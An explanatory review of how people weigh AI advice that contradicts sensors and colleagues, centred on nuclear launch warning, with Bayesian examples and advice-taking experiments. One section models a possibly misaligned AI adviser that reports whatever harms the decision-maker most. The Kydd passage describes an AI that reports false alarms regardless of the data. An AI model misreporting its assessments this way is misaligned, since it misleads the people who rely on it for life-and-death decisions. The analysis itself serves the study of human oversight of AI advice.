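# How people weigh AI advice that contradicts their other instruments in high-stakes decisions

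## The problem of an adviser that disagrees with the instruments

People increasingly make high-stakes decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. A doctor may read a scan that software has already assessed, and a commander may look at a map on which software has marked likely targets. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) notes that military AI consists mainly of decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend an action to a human who decides. How far the person trusts the recommendation hardly matters when it fits everything else they know, but when it contradicts their sensors, training and colleagues, they have to decide how much weight to give it.

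The problem is unusually stark in nuclear warning. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019), a public-affairs scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed an algorithm that could present the case, during a nuclear alert, that no attack is under way. He started from a report by RAND, a US research organisation, that had raised the possibility of AI as a "trusted advisor" in nuclear command, and he wanted to work out what advice such an adviser should give.

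Sankaran bases his answer on a distinction between two strains on the people who watch for an attack, information overload and the dread of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Computers have been relieving the first since the 1950s, and he expects more AI to bring only incremental gains. Faster processing does not relieve the second. He quotes the physicist Richard Garwin, who complained that the warning system leaves the person in charge with little to do except "endorse the claim of the sensors". In past alerts, individuals such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983 had to come up with another explanation themselves, and they relied largely on gut feeling. Sankaran's algorithm would be designed to look for such explanations by examining an alert from angles other than the purely technical one. Its makers would train it on earlier false alerts and warning-system failures so that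 it could quickly test a new alert against them.

This is a short essay, not a design, and the training data look like a serious weakness. Messmer points out that very little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises could easily misread a nuclear one. Sankaran's proposed dataset also consists of false alerts and failures. No country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so the algorithm would have no examples of the event it must not dismiss as a false alarm.

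Sankaran also hoped that the algorithm would reassure decision-makers that they were "sanctioning a valid and justified course of action". That makes sense only if the algorithm sometimes fails to find an innocent explanation, and if its failure counts as evidence that the attack is real. If the software urged restraint at every alert, its advice would not help a president distinguish a real attack from a false alarm.

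### What the algorithm would contradict

The United States checks a missile warning with two kinds of sensor. According to Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines during the first phase of flight, then ground-based radars in Alaska, Greenland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere track its course. This check is officially called "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". Using different principles makes a shared error less likely. For example, sunlight on clouds can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it does not return a radar echo.

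Several people then check the warning before it reaches the president. According to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, human analysts interpret the data and consider whether an attack is plausible given the international situation. A conference of officials then assesses the threat using several independent sources. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, acknowledged in a 2011 instruction that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated", as reported in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026).

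An algorithm that told the president the alert was false would be contradicting satellites, radars, analysts and a conference, after checks at each of these stages had failed to reveal a false alarm. According to Chambers and colleagues, staff correctly identified every past false missile warning before it rose to a presidential decision. On that record, the algorithm would have had nothing to add at the presidential level. But the record contains no real attack and no false alarm that got through every check, so it is weak evidence of how reliable the instruments are when they all agree. Sankaran writes of decision-makers at various levels of the chain of command, and the contradiction would be milder at lower levels, where the algorithm might dispute a single satellite report before the radars had detected anything.

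There is little time to respond to a missile attack. Sankaran gives flight times of eight to 35 minutes, depending on the trajectory. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of the modernisation of US nuclear command, puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes, and at only minutes for some missiles launched from submarines. Detecting and assessing the attack and sending the order take up part of that time. Analysts therefore estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

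The deadline is less strict than it sounds. It exists mostly because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, where an attack could destroy them. Chambers and colleagues stress that a president can always wait, and that the pressure to launch would be high only if the enemy seemed to be attempting a massive strike on US nuclear forces with a good chance of success. They consider this scenario extremely unlikely, but it is also the one in which advice to wait would be hardest to accept. The problem extends to China, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes as developing the ability to launch on warning, with the same exposure to false signals.

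The AI now being brought into nuclear command has a different role from the one Sankaran imagined. According to the Congressional Research Service, the head of Strategic Command has said that the command will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. Hays describes work on AI that helps distinguish real threats from space debris and solar reflections. Such software works inside the warning system, so its mistakes would reach the president as part of the alert. Sankaran's algorithm would be separate from the alert and would contradict it.

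### Judge, adviser and other instruments

Psychologists call the person who receives advice and makes the final decision the "judge", and the person or AI system that gives a recommendation but does not decide the "adviser". *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* sets out their standard framework, in which the judge estimates an unknown quantity, receives an estimate that the adviser has made independently, and then gives a final estimate. During a nuclear alert, the president is the judge.

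Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), in *Advice from artificial intelligence*, draw the same boundary. They exclude AI that acts without human input and the intermediate case of AI that acts unless a human overrides it. In the intermediate case, a person who does nothing has in effect let the machine decide, although the presence of a human watching makes this easy to mistake for advice.

The judge's *other instruments* are all the evidence the judge has besides the AI: sensors, displays, direct observation, colleagues and training. Colleagues also give advice, but they count as instruments here because the question is what happens when the AI contradicts all the other evidence. The basic laboratory framework does not include such evidence, which for a pilot would be an altimeter and a co-pilot. Its judge starts from a personal estimate that may be little more than a guess.

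### Advice to act and advice to hold back

Advice also has a direction. *Advice to act* is advice to take the drastic step, such as firing, launching or treating, and *advice to hold back* is advice not to take it.

Suppose a commander distrusts machines. If an AI wrongly reports an attack and recommends a strike, this distrust prevents a catastrophe. But if the other instruments report an attack and the AI correctly warns that the report is false, the same distrust leads the commander to ignore the warning and launch. Petrov was right to doubt a machine, so his example does not straightforwardly support Sankaran's proposal, which needs people to believe one.

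Caution also carries risk. A warning system can produce a *false alarm*, which is a warning of something that is not there, or a *miss*, which is silence or reassurance about something that is. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) calls it unacceptable for a president either to order a nuclear response to a false warning or to fail to respond to a real attack. Cortino and Murphy explain that US nuclear command works under an "always/never" requirement: operators must always be able to carry out a president's launch order, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. An AI that advises holding back reduces the danger of acting on a false alarm but increases the danger of a miss.

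How many false reports to accept in exchange for speed depends on the stakes. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses sets two standards. For missiles aimed at forces in a regional war, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, because a false report mainly sends people to shelter, while people may die if a report is late. Warning of an attack on North America has to be "unambiguous", because a president might respond with nuclear weapons.

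Testing advice in only one direction also limits what an experiment can show. Suppose officers in a study reject an AI's recommendation to strike. If they distrust the AI, they would probably reject its advice to hold back as well, but if they are reluctant to kill people on thin evidence, they might welcome that advice. Both explanations fit the result, yet they lead to opposite predictions about Sankaran's algorithm. A study can separate them only by varying the direction of the advice.

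### Measuring how much the advice counts

For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the judge moves:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Say an analyst counts 100 vehicles in a satellite image, the AI counts 200, and the analyst settles on 130. The analyst has moved 30 of the 100 vehicles separating the two counts, so the weight of advice is 0.30. A value of 0 means the analyst ignored the advice, 0.5 means they split the difference, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The value is negative if the analyst moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if they move past it. If the advice equals the analyst's first estimate, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined.

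An average weight can mislead. An average of 0.30 could mean that every judge in a group moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that seven in ten ignored it and three in ten adopted it outright. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this warning from earlier work on advice. The difference matters a good deal for a decision like a launch, which has no halfway point.

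For yes-or-no tasks, the usual measure is the *switching rate*, the share of decisions that people change after hearing the advice. The rate depends on whether the denominator is all decisions or only those the AI contradicted. If the AI contradicts 60 out of 100 people and 18 of those 60 switch, the rate is 30% of contradicted decisions but 18% of all decisions.

A judge can also give advice real weight without changing their decision. Suppose an officer puts the probability of an attack at 90% and would recommend launching at anything above 50%, while an AI puts the probability at 10%. With a weight of advice of 0.30, the officer's estimate falls to 66%. This is a large change, but the officer still recommends launching.

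Neither number shows whether the judge was right to move. To determine that, researchers also need to know whether the advice was correct. There are four possible outcomes: the judge follows correct advice, rejects correct advice, follows incorrect advice or rejects incorrect advice. In a nuclear alert, each outcome looks different depending on whether the AI reports an attack. In the table, "correct" means only that the AI is right about whether an attack is under way, not that retaliation would be wise.

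| Outcome | AI advises launching | AI advises holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice, followed | Retaliation for a real attack | False alarm ends without a launch |
| Correct advice, rejected | Real attack goes unanswered | Launch on a false alarm |
| Incorrect advice, followed | Launch on a false alarm | Real attack goes unanswered |
| Incorrect advice, rejected | False alarm ends without a launch | Retaliation for a real attack |

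### Three research traditions

Most of the evidence comes from three bodies of work that developed largely separately. Research on advice-taking studies how people revise their estimates after receiving advice, in tasks that range from general knowledge to business forecasting (*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*). *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 independent datasets from this research, with 17,296 participants.

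More recently, researchers have studied whether people weigh advice differently when it comes from a machine. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is at least as accurate as the alternative, so a doctor who overrules an algorithm that is less accurate than the alternative does not show it. *Algorithm appreciation* means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine than from a person.

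Researchers who study trust in automation look at people who operate machines such as aircraft and alarm systems, often with other instruments to check them against. Their central concern is *automation bias*, which means following a machine more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence. They also distinguish *compliance*, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is staying at ease when it is silent. Advice from an AI that a sounding alarm is false fits neither term neatly, because an operator who follows it stays at ease while the alarm is sounding.

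## Theory of how much weight contradicting advice deserves

To call a judge too trusting or too dismissive, researchers need to know how much weight the advice deserved. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an attack is under way, Bayes' rule specifies how much the evidence should change the probability. The *prior* is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence came in, and the *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

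### An AI that reports a false alarm

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of severe crises involve a real attack, and that the sensors sound an alarm in 95% of attacks and in 1% of crises without one. Out of 40,000 such crises, 2,000 are attacks, and 1,900 of those set off the alarm. The 38,000 crises without an attack produce another 380 alarms. So 1,900 of the 2,280 alarms, or 83%, occur during a real attack. The alarm has a likelihood ratio of 95, which raises the odds of an attack from 1:19 to 5:1.

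Suppose an AI then reports that the alarm is false, which it does in 5% of attacks and 90% of non-attacks. Suppose also that it uses independent data, so it is no more likely to be wrong when the sensors are wrong. It will dismiss 95 of the 1,900 real alarms and 342 of the 380 false ones. Of the 437 alarms it dismisses, 95 are attacks, so its report lowers the probability of attack from 83% to 22%.

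An AI's report that an alarm is false deserves less weight if the AI uses the same data as the sensors, because sunlit clouds that mislead the sensors may mislead the AI too. Suppose the AI reports "false alarm" for only 30% of false alarms, instead of 90%, and still does so for 5% of real ones. Out of 380 false alarms and 1,900 real ones, it then dismisses 114 false alarms, instead of 342, and 95 real ones. The probability of an attack after the AI reports "false alarm" is therefore 95 out of 209, or 45%. If the AI dismisses real and false alarms equally often, the probability stays at 83%.

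| AI, after an alarm | Probability of attack if it reports "false alarm" | Probability of attack if it reports "real attack" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent data | 22% | 98% |
| Same data as the sensors | 45% | 87% |
| Equally likely to dismiss real and false alarms | 83% | 83% |

An ordinary accuracy score would not distinguish the first two AIs. The sensors raise a false alarm in only 1% of non-attacks, so both AIs could correctly report "no attack" in 90% of non-attacks. Evaluators would need each AI's record on only the sensors' false alarms, which would be a small sample. Overall accuracy can mislead even more than this, since an AI that reported "no attack" in every crisis would be right 95% of the time but would deserve no weight.

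The right-hand column is relevant to Sankaran's hope that an algorithm could reassure decision-makers that an attack is real. The independent AI can do this because it almost always dismisses false alarms. When the AI that shares the sensors' data agrees with them, it raises the probability of a real attack by only four percentage points.

An AI report is less likely to change the conclusion when it contradicts several instruments. Suppose that a radar, independent of the other sensors and with the same error rates, also shows an attack. The probability of an attack is then 99.8%, and a "false alarm" report from the independent AI lowers it only to 96%. The report deserves as much weight as before, in that it still divides the odds of an attack by 18, but those odds now start at 475 to 1.

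### How sure the judge must be to act

Whether 22% or 45% is low enough to hold back depends on the cost of each mistake. The expected cost of acting is the probability that there is no attack times the cost of wrongly acting. The expected cost of holding back is the probability of an attack times the cost of wrongly holding back. Acting is the better choice when the probability of an attack exceeds

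$$\text{action threshold} = \frac{\text{cost of wrongly acting}}{\text{cost of wrongly acting} + \text{cost of wrongly holding back}}$$

If wrongly acting and wrongly holding back are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. It rises to 90% if wrongly acting is nine times as bad. It falls to 20% if wrongly holding back is four times as bad, as it might be for a doctor deciding whether to order a harmless test for a dangerous disease.

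Advice can change the right decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold for acting. With a single alarm and the independent AI, it does so for any threshold between 22% and 83%. If wrongly acting is more than five times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold is above 83%, and the judge should hold back even without the AI's advice. When the radar also shows an attack, the AI's caution changes the right decision only if wrongly acting is at least 26 times as bad.

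A ratio like that is plausible for a nuclear launch, because launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, while a president who wrongly waits can still retaliate with the forces that survive. The formula also leaves out the option of gathering more evidence. If another radar reading will arrive in a few minutes, waiting can be better than acting even when the probability is already above the threshold.

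### Combining two numerical estimates

*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the weight that minimises expected error when advice is a number, such as a vehicle count or a dose. It assumes that the judge and the adviser make independent errors centred on the truth. If the judge's error variance (the average squared error) is three times the adviser's, the advice deserves a weight of 75%. If the variances are equal, it deserves 50%. Under these assumptions, even a poor adviser's advice deserves some weight.

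That changes when the errors are correlated. Let $s_1$ be the typical size of the judge's error, $s_2$ the typical size of the adviser's, both as standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between them. Writing out the variance of the weighted average and finding its minimum gives the best weight on the advice:

$$w = \frac{s_1^2 - r s_1 s_2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 r s_1 s_2}$$

If an adviser is twice as noisy as the judge and their errors are independent, the advice deserves a weight of 20%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it deserves zero weight, and at higher correlations the weight is negative, so the judge should move away from the advice. If the adviser is half as noisy as the judge and the correlation is 0.5, the judge should adopt the advice outright. Two equally noisy estimates deserve equal weight at any correlation below 1, but averaging them helps less as the correlation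 rises. It halves the error variance when the errors are independent and cuts it by only 5% when the correlation is 0.9.

Whether a weight of advice of 0.30 is too high or too low depends partly on how independent the adviser's errors are from the person's own. People in laboratory studies tend to give advice less weight than it would deserve if the errors were independent, but the same habit could be right with an AI that shares their data.

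The judge also has to know who is more accurate. Bednarik and Schultze consider a judge who overestimates the adviser's error variance, relative to their own, by a factor of three. If the two are equally accurate, this judge gives the advice a weight of 25% and reduces the error variance by 37.5%, whereas simple averaging would reduce it by 50%. Averaging is the safer rule when differences in ability are small or hard to detect.

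### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, attribute correlated errors to shared cues. In their model, the judge and the AI each average some of the cues in a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the judge already has. When the overlap is complete, the advice adds no information, and the formula above gives it zero weight. For example, suppose an analyst averages four independent counts of the vehicles in an image, and the AI reports only one of those counts. The AI's typical error is then twice the analyst's and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, so the formula gives the AI's count zero weight.

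An analyst who mistook the AI's count for an independent one would give it a weight of 20% and raise their error variance by 12%. Economists call this mistake *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues show that its effect depends on how much the AI's information overlaps with the judge's. With low overlap, the AI still helps the judge. With intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes the judge worse and only a strong one helps. With high overlap, the best arrangement is always for either the judge or the AI to decide alone.

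Treating an AI that shares the sensors' data as independent can also reverse a yes-or-no decision. Suppose wrongly holding back is twice as bad as wrongly acting, so the judge should act when the probability of attack is above 33%. If the AI reports a false alarm, the probability is 45% and the judge should still act. A judge who thinks the data are independent will put it at 22% and hold back, and would have done better without the AI. The same mistake can lead the judge to launch wrongly when the AI agrees with the sensors. If the threshold is 90% and the AI confirms the alarm, the probability is 87%, but this judge will put it at 98% and launch.

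A better AI would not necessarily overlap less with the judge's other sources. In the model, an AI that improves by drawing more cues from the same pool picks up new and redundant ones in fixed proportions, so the overlap stays roughly constant. Adding a new kind of sensor would change the overlap. The model assumes that the judge knows exactly how accurate each source is and is wrong only about how independent the sources are. A judge who also distrusted the AI would give the redundant evidence less weight and suffer less from it.

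### An adviser with a known leaning

An adviser can also err in a predictable direction. Calvert's 1985 article on imperfect advice in *The Journal of Politics* showed that it can be rational to consult sources that favour one's own view, even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy. When an adviser recommends something against their known bias, the surprise alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

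The alert example shows why. Suppose a cautious AI dismisses 98% of false alarms but also 60% of real attacks. If it reports a false alarm, the probability of attack falls only from 83% to 75%, because it so often dismisses real attacks too. If it reports an attack, the probability rises to 99%. An AI with the opposite leaning dismisses only 40% of false alarms and 2% of real attacks. If it reports an attack, the probability rises from 83% to just 89%, but if it reports a false alarm, the probability falls to 20%.

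Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, work out how much bias a judge can tolerate in a source. The source always reports its favoured answer when that answer is true and sometimes when it is false, so a report against its leaning is conclusive. If the judge initially gives the opposite answer a probability of $\pi$, and both mistakes are equally bad, the favoured answer is worth following only if the source reports it in less than $(1-\pi)/\pi$ of the cases where it is false. For example, suppose a judge is 83% sure that an attack is real, and an AI biased towards "no attack" reports that there is none. The judge should still act if the AI dismisses more than about one in five real attacks.

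An online experiment tested whether people reason this way. The 201 participants guessed the colour of a ball after consulting one of two experts with opposite biases. When the expert biased against the more likely colour was the more reliable one, participants chose that expert about three-quarters of the time, whether the prior probability of that colour was 60% or 80%. At 80%, they should have guessed the more likely colour even when this expert contradicted it. Participants focused on the expert's reliability and largely neglected the prior.

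In Calvert's framework, a judge inclined to act learns most from an adviser with the same inclination. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) makes this precise for a policy maker deciding on a project. Suppose the policy maker leans toward the project by 4 units, and its uncertain consequences could add or subtract up to 10. The policy maker will ignore a warning from anyone who leans against the project by more than 2. The most useful adviser also leans toward it by 4, and so objects exactly when the policy maker would want to stop.

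This is a difficulty for Sankaran's algorithm, which is designed to lean toward caution. Whether the AI models now in use also lean toward caution is an empirical question.

The difficulty is worse if the adviser chooses its words for their effect. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) studied mediators who warn one side in a dispute that the other will fight. A mediator who only wants to prevent war has a reason to give this warning whether or not it is true, so neither side should believe it. A mediator who shares your aims is credible when urging restraint, because they would tell you if the enemy were bluffing. Kydd's example of failed mediation is US Secretary of State Alexander Haig's attempt to avert the Falklands War in 1982. Haig's envoy truthfully told the Argentine leader that Britain would fight, and he replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." By contrast,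 Serbia accepted NATO's terms in 1999 after Russia, a sympathetic power, warned of a ground invasion, although Kydd notes that another scholar disputes this reading.

Kydd's argument applies to an AI if its makers trained it only to prevent launches. The president could then expect it to report a false alarm regardless of the data. An AI would be more credible if the president knew that it would report an attack when it found one.

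### An adviser that may be misaligned

A judge may not know whether an opaque AI is biased, or in which direction. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, model a judge who knows only the probability that the adviser is *aligned*, meaning that it truthfully reports its own estimate. A misaligned adviser can report anything, and the judge plans for the most damaging reports possible. The judge does so because they cannot rule out any output, even if the AI is not hostile.

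They prove that the best policy for this judge is to set a "trust region", a range of reports to take at face value. The judge replaces any report outside the region with the closest one inside it, then combines it with their own evidence by Bayes' rule. The region excludes extreme reports because a misaligned adviser could do the most damage with them and an aligned one would seldom make them. For a question with two possible answers, the region shrinks to nothing once the probability of alignment is one half or less, because a misaligned adviser could then cancel out the truthful reports. The judge should then ignore the advice. With more possible answers, advice can be useful at lower probabilities of alignment.

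Dworczak and Smolin's main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs more tests. Suppose ordering unnecessary tests is as bad as failing to order necessary ones, and the AI is 90% likely to be aligned. Their formula gives a trust region from 24% to 76%. If the doctor's own evidence puts the probability of illness at 83% and the AI reports 1%, taking the report at face value would lower the combined probability to about 5%. The doctor should instead treat the report as 24%, the bottom of the trust region, which gives a combined probability of 61%, and order the tests. A doctor who is more than 76% sure of illness should order them whatever this AI reports. If the AI were 99% likely to be aligned, the same report would lower the 83% to 31%, and the doctor should not order the tests.

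Stakes affect the trust region as well as the action threshold. As missing an illness becomes more harmful, the region shifts upward, so the doctor trusts high reports further and low reports less. By symmetry, when wrongly acting is the worse mistake, as with a nuclear launch, the judge should trust reassuring reports further than alarming ones. This is a reason to trust an AI that advises holding back, but only if it is probably aligned.

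A judge with only two options and no other evidence should either follow all of the adviser's reports or ignore them all. Following them requires a minimum probability that the adviser is aligned. This minimum is at least one half, and it rises as the expected gains and losses from acting become more unequal. If one is nine times the other, the minimum is 90%.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes a known probability that the AI is aligned, and nobody has that number for a real AI. It also assumes that the AI's information is independent of the judge's, given the truth. If the two share data, combining their information by Bayes' rule, as the model prescribes, would count the same evidence twice. And if a misaligned AI is merely noisy, or has a bias that the judge can identify, planning for the worst case throws away useful advice. The recommendation to set a rule in advance, rather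 than decide case by case how far to trust the AI, still applies in practice.

### Advice that stops the judge from looking further

Judges can often check advice before acting on it, by ordering a test or waiting for another sensor. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) examines how advice affects this checking. The judge in the paper updates beliefs correctly, knows how reliable the AI is, and gathers more information only when it seems worth the effort. The paper measures the quality of the final decision without subtracting that effort, since patients, for example, care about the treatment and not how hard the doctor worked to choose it.

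They prove that AI advice never lowers the average quality of this judge's decisions when there are only two possible states of the world, but that it can when there are three. In their example, 10% of patients are severely ill and benefit greatly from a treatment, 30% are at low risk and benefit slightly, and the treatment harms the other 60%. Without AI, the doctor runs tests. With AI, the doctor has a tool that identifies the severe cases perfectly. When it does not flag a patient, the doctor reasons that the treatment is twice as likely to harm as to help, and neither tests nor treats. Low-risk patients whom testing would have identified go untreated, and decision quality falls by about 17.6%, even though the AI made no mistakes and the doctor reasoned correctly. The doctor is still better off overall because the savings on tests outweigh this loss.

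The guarantee for two states may not cover a nuclear alert. An alert is either real or false, but a president might also need to distinguish a massive attack from a single accidental launch, and an AI that was good at ruling out a massive attack could discourage officials from checking for an accidental launch. The guarantee also requires the judge to update correctly. As the double-counting example showed, a judge who mistakes shared data for independent data can do worse with advice even when there are only two possibilities.

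### Warnings from a rival

Someone who advises a judge to hold back may benefit if the judge does. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, considers two competing AI labs. Each has a private system for detecting dangers from future AI and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that receives a warning from its rival may suspect the rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

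In the model, labs that fear losing their position set their risk thresholds too high, so even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated action. A lab that discloses selectively to make a warning look more severe can also undermine trust in the evidence it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself. A lab would have less reason to exaggerate without the race, and its rival could check the evidence if it were open.

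Believing in a danger may not be enough to change behavior either. In another model of the race to build advanced AI, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a limited disaster convinces the competitors that the danger is greater than they thought, but does little to slow them, because the winner takes nearly everything and anyone who holds back still stands to lose a great deal. The disaster can even speed up the race if a competitor rates its own odds above its rival's. It slows the race only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for instance by leading regulators to make developers liable for the harm they cause.

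## Estimation experiments on how far people move toward advice

Psychologists have mostly studied how much weight people give advice by comparing participants' estimates before and after they receive it. This design, the judge-advisor system, goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). Experimenters often pay participants for accuracy to give them a reason to use the advice well.

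Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, ran a typical estimation experiment. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then repeated each question, showing the student's first answer beside one drawn at random from 50 answers by earlier students. A student who had guessed 1905 might see 1830. The students weren't told the correct answers during the experiment, and they earned one shekel, about 30 US cents, for each final answer with a smaller error than average.

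The average weight of advice was 0.27. The advisers were about as accurate as the students, so a weight near 0.5 would have been reasonable, but 28 of the 30 students averaged less than that. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best average weight was 0.44. Seeing the advice cut the students' average error from 56 years to 45, and using the best weight would have cut it by only a few per cent more. Small differences in weight have little effect on an averaged estimate, but they can change a yes-or-no decision.

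The advice in these experiments is a higher or lower number, not a recommendation to act or hold back, so the results concern how people handle contradiction in general.

### The average and its spread

Bailey and colleagues combined 346 results from 53 articles in a meta-analysis and found an average weight of advice of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). Individual experiments vary much more than this interval around the average. The variation they estimated within and between studies implies a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a new experiment could easily produce an average anywhere from 0.07 to 0.71. Sampling error explained less than 1% of the variation.

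Experimenters' descriptions of the adviser had the largest effect on how much weight participants gave the advice. The average weight was 0.32 when the description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48, just under equal weight, when it suggested good advice. When the description was neutral, people gave advice a weight of 0.55 on subjective or uncertain questions, such as forecasts, and 0.35 on questions with a definite answer. A missile alert has features of both, since whether an attack is under way is a matter of fact but nobody can look up the answer in time. Participants' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference, although few studies included children or people over 65.

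The true average may be lower than 0.39. Bailey and colleagues found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature. Researchers also usually record a weight of zero for judges who move away from the advice, which raises the average.

### Ignoring, splitting and adopting

Few judges move 39% of the way on every question. Yaniv sorted his students' 450 final answers by the implied weight on the advice, which was 0.3 or less in 58% of them, between 0.4 and 0.6 in 20%, and 0.7 or more in 22%. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, which Bednarik and Schultze describe, judges chose one of the two estimates close to half the time, averaged them in about 20% of cases, and used some other weighting in the rest.

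The average weight can therefore be low even when people sometimes move a long way toward the advice. If judges ignore the advice 40% of the time and their average weight is 0.30, they give it an average weight of 0.50 when they do use it. Yaniv's figures also suggest that, about one time in five, judges rely mainly on the advice of someone who is no better than they are.

### Why people discount advice

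Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. People who know more about a subject can recall more support for their first answer, so they should discount advice more. Consistent with this, the more accurate half of his students gave advice a weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the less accurate half. Bailey and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Trouche and colleagues as a reason to doubt this explanation.

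Another possibility is that people think they are better than average. Yaniv rejected it because his students responded sensibly to how much they knew, but people can do that and still overrate their knowledge. Fairly modest overconfidence would be enough to produce the whole effect. If errors are independent, a weight of 0.27 on advice is right for a judge whose adviser typically makes errors 1.6 times as large as the judge's own, and the meta-analytic average of 0.39 is right when the adviser's errors are 1.25 times as large.

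An experiment by Minson and Mueller, whose abstract appears in Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, bears on both accounts. Pairs of people gave another pair's estimate less weight than individuals gave another individual's, and the pairs' greater confidence fully accounted for the difference. This seems to be evidence for overconfidence, since the advice also came from two people. Hugo Mercier argued in a comment on the same page that the result also fits Yaniv's explanation well, and two people who have talked a question over do have more reasons for their answer. The result is worrying for a command post, where a whole staff may have agreed on an assessment before seeing AI advice that contradicts it.

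People might also anchor on their first estimate, adjusting away from it but stopping too soon. Yaniv's procedure makes this more likely, because the first answer stays on the screen. Anchoring alone does not explain why people so often ignore advice entirely or adopt it outright, or why they give more weight to advisers with a better reputation. Yaniv also considered whether people stay near their first estimate because they feel committed to it. He thought this unlikely, because his students answered in private and never had to justify themselves. An officer who has already reported an attack to a superior has much more to lose by changing their mind.

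The access-to-reasons account matters most in practice. If people discount advice because they cannot see the reasons behind it, explaining the advice should lead them to give it more weight. Sankaran's algorithm would explain its advice by offering a specific innocent cause for the alert. If people discount advice mainly because they are overconfident, an explanation would help less.

Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, found that experienced judges took some advice even from novices, apparently because people are reluctant to reject help completely. The paper's subtitle also includes sharing responsibility, a motive that is likely to be stronger when a mistake would be terrible.

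### When the advice is far from the judge's own estimate

An AI that reports a false alarm while every sensor shows an attack is about as far from the judge's view as an adviser can be. Yaniv tested the effect of this distance in two further studies. In one, 48 students received other students' real answers, which were on average 24, 50 or 94 years from their own. In the other, a computer created advice for 76 students by adding or subtracting roughly 18, 43 or 72 years. He again compared the more accurate half of the judges with the less accurate half.

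| Average weight of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advice, more accurate judges | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real advice, less accurate judges | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Artificial advice, more accurate judges | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Artificial advice, less accurate judges | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both studies, the more accurate judges gave distant advice less weight. Yaniv suggests that they took a large gap to mean that the adviser was wrong, while judges who knew less were more willing to think that they were wrong themselves. In the study with artificial advice, judges also gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the true answer than to advice that pointed away from it, so they had some sense of when contradicting advice was right.

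Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, thought three categories of distance were too coarse. They ran six experiments with 344 participants in total, who estimated distances between capitals, calories in food or dates in German history. A computer generated the advice from each participant's first answer. In most of the experiments, the advice differed from that answer by 5% to as much as 75% or 150%, in small steps.

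They found that the weight people gave to advice rose steeply with its distance from their first estimate, peaked at a distance of about 64%, and then drifted down, whereas Yaniv had found a decline. Their pooled equation implies weights of roughly 0.15 at a distance of 5%, just over 0.3 at the peak and 0.27 at 150%. The weight was low for near advice because participants mostly kept their first estimate. In two of the experiments, they kept it about 80% of the time when the advice was closest. Participants seem to have treated the difference as too small to bother with. *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking* reports the same curved pattern.

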